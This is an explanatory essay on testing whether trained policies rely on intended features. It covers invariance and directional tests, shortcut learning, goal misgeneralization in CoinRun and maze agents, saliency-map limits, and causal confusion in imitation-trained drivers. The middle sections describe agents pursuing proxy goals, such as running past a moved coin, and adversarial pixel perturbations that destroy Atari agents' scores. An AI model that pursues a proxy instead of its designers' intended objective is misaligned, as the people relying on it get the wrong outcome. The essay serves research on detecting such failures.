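# Does an Unchanged Decision Show That a Policy Tracks the Right Features?

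## What an unchanged decision can show

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. Usually the rule is a trained neural network, such as one that turns camera images into steering commands or the pixels of a game into joystick moves. It is hard to tell from the network's weights what the rule depends on, so researchers alter the input and check whether the action changes. The action can stay the same because the policy relies on the features its designers had in mind, which is what researchers often conclude. It can also stay the same because the policy relies on something else that the alteration left alone, or because the policy hardly uses its input.

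Suppose a ticket inspector on a train looks at a passenger's ticket and nods, then nods again after the passenger changes coats. An inspector who reads the date on the ticket would nod both times, but so would one who only glances at the ticket's colour or one who nods at everybody. The second nod therefore doesn't show which kind of inspector this is. Yesterday's ticket in the right colour is a better test, because an inspector who nods at it is not reading the date.

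### Terms

The term "policy" comes from the study of agents that act over time, but we also use it loosely here for classifiers and language models, since they map an input to a label or an answer.

Decision invariance means that the action stays the same when the input changes in a specified way, such as a different coat, a different background or a typo. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define this formally in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be a property that should not influence the prediction, such as the sentiment of a product review when the task is to predict how helpful readers will find it. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if its output is the same for any two values z and z′: f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)). A tester who swaps "Great shoes!" for "Bad shoes!"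 produces one such pair. A test covers only the pairs that someone thought to write, not practically every possible pair, as the definition requires.

An intended feature is a property of the situation that, by the designers' objective, should determine the action. A shortcut is a feature or rule that gives the right action in training but is not what should determine it, and that fails when circumstances change. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write a robot's observation as a mixture of the two, u for the intended feature and v for the shortcut. When a robot picks up an object, u might be the object's shape and pose, and v the texture of a background that always accompanied the object in the training videos. An ideal policy, choosing action a, then satisfies

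P(a|u,v) = P(a|u)

In words, anyone who already knows u learns nothing more about the action from v.

A designer wants the policy to be invariant to v, but also to track u, meaning that its action changes when u changes in a way that matters. These are separate properties. A robot arm that makes the same motion whatever lies on the table is invariant to v but doesn't track u. Veitch and colleagues met the extreme case while training a classifier to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. They penalized it for letting its predictions vary with the presence of words like "not". When they set the penalty too high, the classifier returned the same label for every input, which made it invariant but useless.

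Decision invariance is also easy to confuse with a stable relation, which is a relation between a feature and the correct answer that is the same in every environment. An environment is a source of data with its own conditions, such as one hospital or one website. One checks decision invariance by altering a single case and comparing the policy's actions before and after the change. Checking for a stable relation requires comparing how the feature relates to the answer in different environments. Invariant risk minimization is a training method for finding stable relations. Veitch and colleagues describe counterfactual invariance, by contrast, as "example-wise", and data from a single environment are enough to train for it.

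A predictor can rely on a relation that holds across settings without being invariant to edits, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose enthusiastic reviewers write longer, more detailed reviews, and readers on every website find such reviews more helpful. Detail is then a stable predictor of helpfulness, but a predictor that is invariant to sentiment must ignore the part of the detail that enthusiasm produced, because changing the sentiment would have changed it. Conversely, a classifier can keep its decisions unchanged under every edit a tester tries on scans from one hospital, yet rely on a relation that fails at another.

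### Many rules fit the same training data

Shortcuts are a real concern because training often fails to single out the intended rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could classify these images correctly, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location. The network learned to use location, so it did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere. People would have wanted it to use shape, but the training data did not indicate which rule was intended.

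Suppose an invariance test on this network adds a little noise to a star, and the answer stays "star". We would expect that result under any of the three rules. Moving the star into a moon's corner would expose the location rule, and enlarging a moon would expose the pixel-count rule, but the tester has to think of the rival rule first, which is harder than it sounds. Geirhos and colleagues retell the story of some rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by seeing subtle differences in colour, which was surprising given rats' poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

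D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. These two versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% in the first and under 5% in the second.

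Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did little to predict its score on the pixelated pictures. In the game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the far right during training, so an agent could succeed by learning either "get the coin" or "go right". A policy may therefore have learned a shortcut unless a test has ruled that out.

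### Should the action have changed, and did it?

An unchanged action is a good sign only if the correct action also stayed the same. An irrelevant change leaves the correct action the same, while a relevant change makes a different action correct. In either case the policy may keep its action or change it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The action stayed the same | The action changed |
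|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change (should stay) | Steady. Fits tracking, an untouched shortcut, or a policy that ignores its input | Brittle. The policy uses something that should not matter |
| Relevant change (should change) | Excessively invariant. The policy missed a difference that mattered | Responsive. Evidence of tracking, if the new action is the correct one |

Robustness tests usually look for brittleness, and language models still show it. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, a 2026 benchmark paper, cites earlier findings that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change accuracy by tens of percentage points. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for generating harmless rewordings, lists cases where a slip that a real user could make caused a model to change a correct multiple-choice answer to a wrong one,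 although the answer options were byte-for-byte identical. A study of average accuracy alone could have missed such changes, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

However, a model that gives the same answer to everything would pass a test suite made only of irrelevant changes, so careful test designers pair items where the answer should stay the same with items where it should change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes both kinds in CheckList, a testing method adapted from software engineering. An invariance test makes an edit that preserves the correct label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the prediction in a known way.

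Ribeiro and colleagues ran a pair of tests on two language models that judge whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Both models scored about 91% on the ordinary benchmark. In the first test, an invariance test, the tester replaces a person's name in both questions, and the verdict should stay the same. In the second, the tester replaces the name in only one question, so the questions now concern different people and are no longer duplicates. The models failed the first test 11.8% and 9.4% of the time, and the second 35.1% and 30.1% of the time. An auditor who ran only the invariance test would have found that the models kept their verdict about nine times in ten, but not that they also kept it in roughly a third of the cases where it should have changed.

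Contrast sets apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to existing test items that typically changed the right answer. For example, a caption that correctly describes two dogs face to face becomes false when "two" is changed to "three". This is the reverse of an adversarial example, in which an attacker edits the input to change the model's answer while the right answer stays the same. The researchers then counted how often a model got every item in a set right, including the original. On the picture-and-caption task, a model with 76.4% accuracy on the original test did so for 30.1% of the sets.

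Their result for a grammar parser is starker. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser got every sentence right in only 17.3% of such sets, which suggests that it mostly used the same attachment whatever words followed. The edited items were not simply harder, since human scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where the researchers tested themselves.

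More recent models show the same imbalance. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) examines seven language models that grade other texts. The models kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that altered what they were supposed to measure. The best model reacted to 56.1% of those. A test that included only edits that should not matter would have made these models look reliable.

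Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, hint at where such steadiness comes from. They asked six language models from 2025 to solve 50 programming problems, then damaged the problem statements. With 90% of the prompt gone, the models still produced code that passed the original tests in 85% of cases. (One passage describes each step as deleting a tenth of the *remaining* words, in which case ten steps would remove about 65%.) When the researchers swapped a single decisive word, such as "max" for "min", only 54% of the programs departed from the original solution. Even that count is lenient, because any program that failed the original tests counted as adapted, including one that was merely broken.

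Much of the resilience depended on the function's descriptive name. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral word, the median pass rate under heavy deletion fell to 65%. With the descriptive name in place, a model could apparently recall the standard solution and use little else.

Some relevant changes to a problem alter the method it needs as well as the answer. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) pairs each mathematics problem with two edited versions, one that the original method still solves and one that requires harder reasoning. A model that has learned a procedure but not when to use it would be expected to solve the first and fail the second, although a model could also fail the second because it is harder.

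Passing both kinds of item does not prove that a policy tracks the right features. Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, meaning they can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but not that it is right, because nobody can write down every input near a given case.

### A shortcut that never shows, until it decides

A policy's action can stay the same when a feature changes, even though the policy uses that feature. A small invented policy shows this precisely. It computes 2u + v, where u is the intended feature and v is a shortcut, and goes right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. In both training and testing, u and v are always +1 or −1.

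| u | v | 2u + v | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +3 | right |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | right |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | left |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | left |
| +0.4 | +1 | +1.8 | right |
| +0.4 | −1 | −0.2 | left |

In the first four rows, flipping v never changes the action. The condition P(a|u,v) = P(a|u) holds exactly, and the policy tracks u. A tester could try every combination of these values and find no fault, even though flipping v shifts the sum by 2 each time. In the last two rows, the intended signal weakens to 0.4, as it might in fog or on a worn sensor. The correct action is still "right", but v now determines which action the policy takes. This happens whenever u lies between −0.5 and +0.5, because 2|u| is then less than 1, so the tester's finding holds for the states tested but not for the whole policy.

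### How much one result should move an observer

In the second example, an observer gives even odds to two hypotheses: the policy uses the intended feature, or it uses a shortcut. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a test equal the odds before it times the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two hypotheses.

Suppose the tester makes a change that touches neither feature, and both hypotheses give a 0.95 probability that the action stays the same. If it does stay the same, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so the odds remain even. A thousand such results would also leave them even, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

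If the tester changes the intended feature and leaves the shortcut alone, an unchanged action has a probability of 0.05 under the intended-feature hypothesis and 0.95 under the shortcut hypothesis. Seeing the action stay the same therefore moves the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of the shortcut, and the observer should be 95% sure of it. If the tester instead changes the shortcut and leaves the intended feature alone, an unchanged action favours the intended feature by the same 19 to 1. So a "should not change" item can be informative, provided that it changes the particular shortcut under suspicion.

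Adding a third hypothesis, that the policy ignores its input, shows why one kind of test item is not enough. Suppose an observer gives equal probability to this hypothesis, to the policy tracking the intended feature, and to it tracking the shortcut. The tester alters the shortcut, and the action stays the same. The probability of this result is 0.95 if the policy tracks the intended feature, 0.05 if it tracks the shortcut, and 1 if it ignores its input, so the observer's beliefs become 47.5%, 2.5% and 50%. The shortcut is now unlikely, but the observer thinks it slightly more likely that the policy ignores its input than that it tracks the intended feature. Then the tester alters the intended feature, and the action changes. The probabilities of this result are 0.95, 0.05 and 0, so belief in the intended feature rises to about 99.7%, higher than either item alone would have raised it. This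 calculation assumes that the two results are independent given each hypothesis.

### Why a changed action counts for more

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) considers shifting an Atari-playing agent's input slightly in one direction, meaning a fixed pattern of small changes to the pixels. Korkmaz points out that if the shift pushes the agent towards one particular action across many states, that is evidence that the direction corresponds to a feature the policy uses. If the shift has no such consistent effect, the policy may still use the feature, because one feature can call for different actions in different situations.

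Experiments in the same paper show that testing an agent only with random noise can make it look robust when it isn't. Korkmaz measured the damage to an agent's score on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means a score as bad as if the agent had picked the worst action at every step. In the game RoadRunner, random noise caused damage of 0.027. A perturbation of the same size, computed from a single state to push the policy towards a different action and then added to every frame, caused damage of 0.961. In Pong, the two figures were 0.045 and 1.0.

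A policy may sometimes change its action after edits that should not matter, so changes after other edits count as evidence only to the extent that they happen more often than this background rate. For this reason, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* plots the changes in action from harmless edits beside those from other edits. A change shows that the policy uses the altered direction, which is a good sign only if the designers meant it to use that direction.

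Choosing among a few actions also makes an unchanged decision more likely. A game agent typically scores each available action and takes the one with the highest score. A small change to the input shifts all the scores a little, but the agent acts differently only if another action's score becomes the highest. In the simplest case, each score is a weighted sum of the input's features. The change's effect on the gap between two scores then depends on the difference between the two actions' weights. A random change spread over thousands of pixels mostly cancels out in that sum, so it can leave the action the same even when a change of equal size, aligned with the difference in weights, would alter it.

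If the altered state is close to the original and the leading action has a wide margin, the action will usually stay the same whichever features the policy uses. This is true even when the altered feature is the intended one. For the policy that acts on 2u + v, lowering u from 1 to 0.8 with v at +1 reduces the sum from 3 to 2.6, and the agent still goes right. A tester who assumed that an unchanged action means the policy ignores the altered feature would wrongly conclude that it ignores u, which has twice the weight of v.

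## Game agents that ignore a moved goal

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) made a simple relevant change to the game by moving the coin. Their agent learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to increase that reward.

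Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the episode, and nothing else earned points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, until it reached the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach.

The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it, and continued to the end of the level. This is excessive invariance, because the agent's route stayed the same when the right route had changed.

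Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about has a capability failure instead. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it could do the task well after a little further tuning. Their definition uses "goal" to describe behaviour, so the network need not represent a goal or want anything.

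Langosco and colleagues also give a formal criterion for goal misgeneralization, which compares how probable the agent's path is under two mixtures of policies. One mixture contains agents that each pursue some reward, and the other contains "devices" that simply react to what is in front of them. A case counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the path is more probable under the agent mixture. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture (lower means more probable). For a path that wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the judgment in CoinRun is based on experiments with the agent's behaviour.

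### Why 100,000 levels gave no warning

Before anyone moved the coin, the agent had done well on thousands of different layouts. The coin was at the end of every one of those levels, so an agent that just heads right would have done as well as one that seeks coins. No number of such successes could show that the agent had learned to seek coins.

The variety in layouts still helped the agent learn to get through levels, though it didn't teach the agent what to look for there. Without that variety, agents tend to memorize action sequences that fail in any new layout.

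Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, make the distinction exact. Let V(π; θ) be the total reward that policy π can expect in level θ, with later rewards discounted. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal ("go to the end") is also best for the true goal ("get the coin"):

argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_true(π; θ)

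In such a level, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly never loses reward for doing so. That can happen only in distinguishing levels, where some such policy does badly on the true goal.

Including a few distinguishing levels in training may not prevent a policy from pursuing the proxy. Suppose the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α on average. Training usually finds only a policy within some margin ε of the best one, so if α is no larger than ε, it can return the proxy-chasing policy. For example, if one level in a thousand is distinguishing, that policy loses at most 0.001, and training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may not correct it. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible.

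Langosco and colleagues trained further CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomizing only 2% of the levels made the agents much better at going to a moved coin, and randomizing more helped further. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the same project, adamShimi took the chart to show a threefold drop in the failure, along with more cases of the agent dying or getting stuck.

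Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agents also ran to the end of the level when the coin was in the middle. When the researchers spread the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

### Did the agent ignore the coin entirely?

Even an agent that pays no attention to the coin will sometimes hit it, because the coin may lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Their original agent, trained only with coins at the end of the level, missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have slightly influenced where it went.

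Other measurements suggest that any pull toward the coin was small. Shah and colleagues' original agent earned nearly the same reward whether the moved coin was visible or invisible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent of the same kind on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only cycled through moves to the right. They think the difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. The invisible-coin test is better here because it compares an agent with itself, which holds skill constant.

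The agent still finds the coin 59% of the time after the coin is moved. Without a baseline, that rate might have seemed to show that the agent partly tracks the coin.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) reaches the same conclusion using a formal definition of intention, which depends on whether an agent would adapt its behaviour if something else guaranteed the outcome. The original CoinRun agent keeps running right when the coin is guaranteed, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end when the coin is right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

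### Cheese in the corner, and too many keys

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze game, where the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they placed it randomly, the mouse still went to that corner.

They then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a region at the upper right, and widened that region from size 1 to size 16. Agents found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until it was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, since the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

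That is a slower recovery than in CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference. This may be because a mistaken policy loses less in the maze. A mouse that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese as long as the region is small, and can look around from there. A coin placed anywhere in a CoinRun level may be far behind an agent that has run to the end. If so, the number of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy matters less than how badly the proxy does in them.

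In another game, Keys and Chests, the proxy never perfectly matched the reward. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. At test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

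### Right, wall or coin?

When the agent goes to the end of the level, its rule might be to keep moving right or to head for the wall that stood beside the coin in every training level. Moving the coin can't distinguish these two rules, but letting the agent walk through the wall can.

| Rule | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Wall the agent can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Reaches the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
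| Go to the end wall | Reaches the end | Reaches the end | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
| Keep moving right | Reaches the end | Reaches the end | Passes through and carries on |

Langosco and colleagues built levels with such a wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

This result is strange because another part of the same network gave a high reward estimate near the wall. The network has two outputs: the actor, which chooses the action, and the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made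 no significant difference at any stage. In the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lay in training, but the actor still moved the agent onward.

The agent's actions can differ from what the critic's estimate suggests because, as jbkjr and Langosco explain, the agent doesn't use that estimate when it chooses an action. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that the actor could fail in this way even if the critic had learned the correct values.

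The wall test is also limited because, as the researchers acknowledge, other objectives might explain the behaviour. They wanted to show that a plausible proxy existed and to compare the alternatives they had thought of. "Keep moving right" is the simplest rule that fits all the results so far.

### What attribution maps can add

Researchers can also look inside an agent's network to find out what it relies on. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Langosco and colleagues made these maps for the critic by calculating how much a small change to each pixel would alter its estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, which agrees with the other tests. But the researchers found it hard to tell whether a highlighted object raised or lowered the estimate, since buzzsaws, which are obstacles,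 sometimes seemed to raise it. They concluded only that the wall appeared more important than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

By contrast, Jacob Hilton and colleagues had earlier analysed a CoinRun agent on ordinary levels in *Understanding RL Vision*, and their maps showed positive value for the coin. jbkjr and Langosco tested that published agent on levels where they had moved the coin, and it ran past the coin just as their own agent had. On these levels, the maps generally no longer showed any positive value for the coin. Hilton replied that the agent had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the altered levels were even less familiar to it than jbkjr and Langosco had realized, but he agreed that it was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

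The first maps may have been accurate about the critic on ordinary levels. But they did not cover levels where the coin was somewhere else, so we can't infer from them that the actor would follow it there.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers make such inferences. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about game agents based on saliency maps, only three of which came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. They then tested three such claims of their own by changing the state of an Atari game and recomputing the maps.

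In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can open a tunnel through them to reach the top layers. The saliency map highlighted the area around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should be salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The pattern also did not persist when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. The tunnel's salience depended on its position, much as the CoinRun agent's success depended on where the coin was.

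Their second test used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's marker. The researchers altered the display in four ways: resetting the score to zero every few steps, showing random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. The agent's performance fell by differing amounts, typically because it died early, yet the saliency maps stayed much the same. So a map can stay the same when behaviour changes, just as an action can stay the same when the sum behind it changes. The fall in performance is better evidence than the map that the agent used the displayed score.

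In the third test, enemies seemed to light up more when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent was watching for them. But moving the enemies nearer or farther away made almost no difference to how much they lit up.

These case studies cover agents trained with one algorithm on two games, so they don't show how often saliency maps are misleading. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses, which seems right for CoinRun. If a map highlights a wall, that is a good reason to test the agent on a level where it can pass through the wall.

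### Colour or shape?

In the coin and cheese experiments, the agent could use position as an easy proxy for the goal. Langosco and colleagues removed that proxy in another maze by putting the reward, a yellow diagonal line, at a random place. At test, the agent chose between a red line and a yellow gem. It took the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. In the 2021 version of the experiment, an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

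These agents appear to favour colour over shape. The training reward never distinguished the two, so choosing by colour is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this preference by training more than 1,000 agents in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the game shrank each picture before the agent saw it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The two yellows were also slightly different shades. After they fixed both problems, most of their first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference.

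Then they swapped the red line for a green one, and many of the agents now went for the line. Others still chose the gem, although the agents differed only in the random seed. This is probably because a network receives colour as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red or the green grid, and which one it comes to use is arbitrary. A green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training in the green grid, but it registers as zero in the red grid, where the yellow gem still appears at full strength. An agent that uses the red grid therefore goes for the gem.

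The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. On plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. However, some agents behaved in ways the account doesn't predict. Out of 512 agents that differed only in their seeds, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Because of this underspecification, a finding about one trained agent may not hold for another, even if only the seed differs.

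Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested a wider range of objects and found that shape usually outweighs colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as red crosses and blue diamonds. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and 96 trained on two goals, one after the other. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 test objects, some in colours or shapes that no agent had trained on, made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

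The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, using three quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in an average of 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This average covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object. Agents can thus have orderly preferences between things that their training never required them to choose between.

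Brown and Young also fitted a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. The model includes a table of how strongly training on one feature raises the value of another. According to the table, whether shape or colour matters more depends on the particular shape. The predicted value of a new object, relative to the goal, is the sum of the table's entries for each pairing of its features with the goal's features, divided by the same sum for the goal paired with itself. For an agent with no initial preferences that trains on a red cross, a blue cross has a predicted 7.87/12.57 = 0.63 of the goal's value and a red ring only 0.25, so shape matters much more than colour. If the goal is a red diamond, the predictions are 0.42 for a blue diamond and 0.47 for a red ring, so colour matters slightly more. As predicted, the agent that trained on a red cross favoured crosses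 over red objects, and the one that trained on a red diamond favoured red objects over diamonds.

The earlier colour result and this shape result need not conflict. Both teams used convolutional networks, a standard type for images, and the same training algorithm, PPO. But Langosco and colleagues' agent saw a 64-by-64-pixel picture in which the line often vanished, while Brown and Young's agents saw 128 by 128 pixels, with 16 by 16 for each object. The weakest feature in the newer study was black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. Agents seem to usually follow whichever colour or shape is easiest to pick out in the pictures they see. However, Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much the seed can matter.

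Earlier training also affected what the agents preferred later. An agent that first learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds. An agent that went from red diamonds to red crosses barely came to value crosses, apparently because it could already find the goal by its color. Someone who looked only at the last stage of training would have expected both agents to seek crosses.

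### Training an agent to follow the coin

The simplest remedy is to vary the coin's position during training, but the designer has to know that the position needs varying. Shah and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty, because many features of the world stay fixed throughout training and nobody can list them all in advance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on levels chosen by an adversary, which looks for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best possible policy would. If a mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary can raise regret by moving the cheese away from the corner, and it keeps doing so until the mouse follows the cheese. If training brings the worst-case regret to within ε of the lowest possible value, the agent's reward will be within ε of the best possible on any later mix of the same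 levels. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have no regret on any of them, so the lowest possible worst case is zero, and regret on the later mix can't exceed the worst case.

In the maze experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but they still sometimes produced agents that pursued the proxy. The guarantee also assumes that developers can generate levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Developers who never thought of putting a coin in the middle of a level may have written a simulator that can't put one there.

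Armstrong and colleagues' method uses no reward information from levels where the coin has been moved. Their agent first trains in the usual way, with the coin at the end. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, and an algorithm called ACE compares data from those levels with the training data. ACE produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person looks at an example image for each and picks the right one, and the agent trains further on the new levels with that reward function.

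The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choosing between them, got it in 65.42%. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and fetched the coin. That behavior is better evidence of tracking than the success rates are. But the ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the experiment covers only this one game. The algorithm is proprietary, and a developer can't use it without sample levels in which the coin has already moved.

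## Imitation-trained drivers and the brake light

The game agents learned from reward, but many robots and self-driving systems learn from demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of this imitation learning, developers record what an expert sees and does at each moment, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. This training does not separate what caused the expert's action from what merely accompanied it.

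Causal confusion is a failure in which an imitator relies on a correlate or an effect of the expert's action instead of its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with two hypothetical networks trained to imitate the same recordings of an expert driver. One sees the full view from the driver's seat, and the other sees that view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the expert's actions well, but only the network with the covered dashboard can drive. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network that sees it has learned to brake when the light is on. Because braking causes the light to come on, that network brakes only when the car is already braking.

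### How an effect comes to predict its cause

Suppose the camera records ten frames a second and a pedestrian steps into the road. In the first frame the light is off, and the expert sees the pedestrian and brakes. In the second frame the light is on because the expert has just braked. The pedestrian is still there, so the expert keeps braking until the road is clear. The expert then releases the brake, and the light goes out one frame later.

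The light therefore shows the expert's previous action, but it nearly always matches the current one too, because both result from the situation a moment earlier. The pedestrian made the expert brake then, which lit the light, and the pedestrian is still there a tenth of a second later, so the expert has the same reason to brake now.

A ten-minute recording at ten frames per second has 6,000 frames. If the expert brakes 20 times for three seconds each, the rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. That makes 40 wrong frames, so the rule is right 99.3% of the time. A network that detected pedestrians but sometimes missed a distant one could easily do worse, so training may favour the light.

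Testing the network on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem. The same expert made those recordings, and the light came on in them because the expert braked, so the rule would again be right about 99.3% of the time. On the road, however, the network's own actions control the light. The light is off when the trip begins, so the network doesn't brake, and the light stays off. In the recordings, an error in the first frame of braking had little effect on later frames, because the expert had braked anyway and the light was on in the next frame. On the road, nobody brakes when the network makes that error, so every later frame looks like the one it got wrong.

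### Setting the light by hand

If the dashboard light were wired to a switch, flipping the switch would be an intervention, because it would set one variable by hand and leave everything else alone. De Haan and colleagues point out that the expert's braking would not depend on the light, whereas a network that relies on the light would brake whenever the switch was on.

| Road | Light | Expert | Network that follows the light | Network that never brakes |
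|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | On | Brakes | Brakes | Drives on |
| Clear | Off | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| Clear | On, by switch | Drives on | Brakes | Drives on |
| Pedestrian | Off, by switch | Brakes | Drives on | Drives on |

Here an unchanged decision helps show that the policy tracks the right features, because switching the brake light changes the suspected shortcut. The switch breaks the correlation between the light and the road, which holds in all but a few frames of ordinary recordings.

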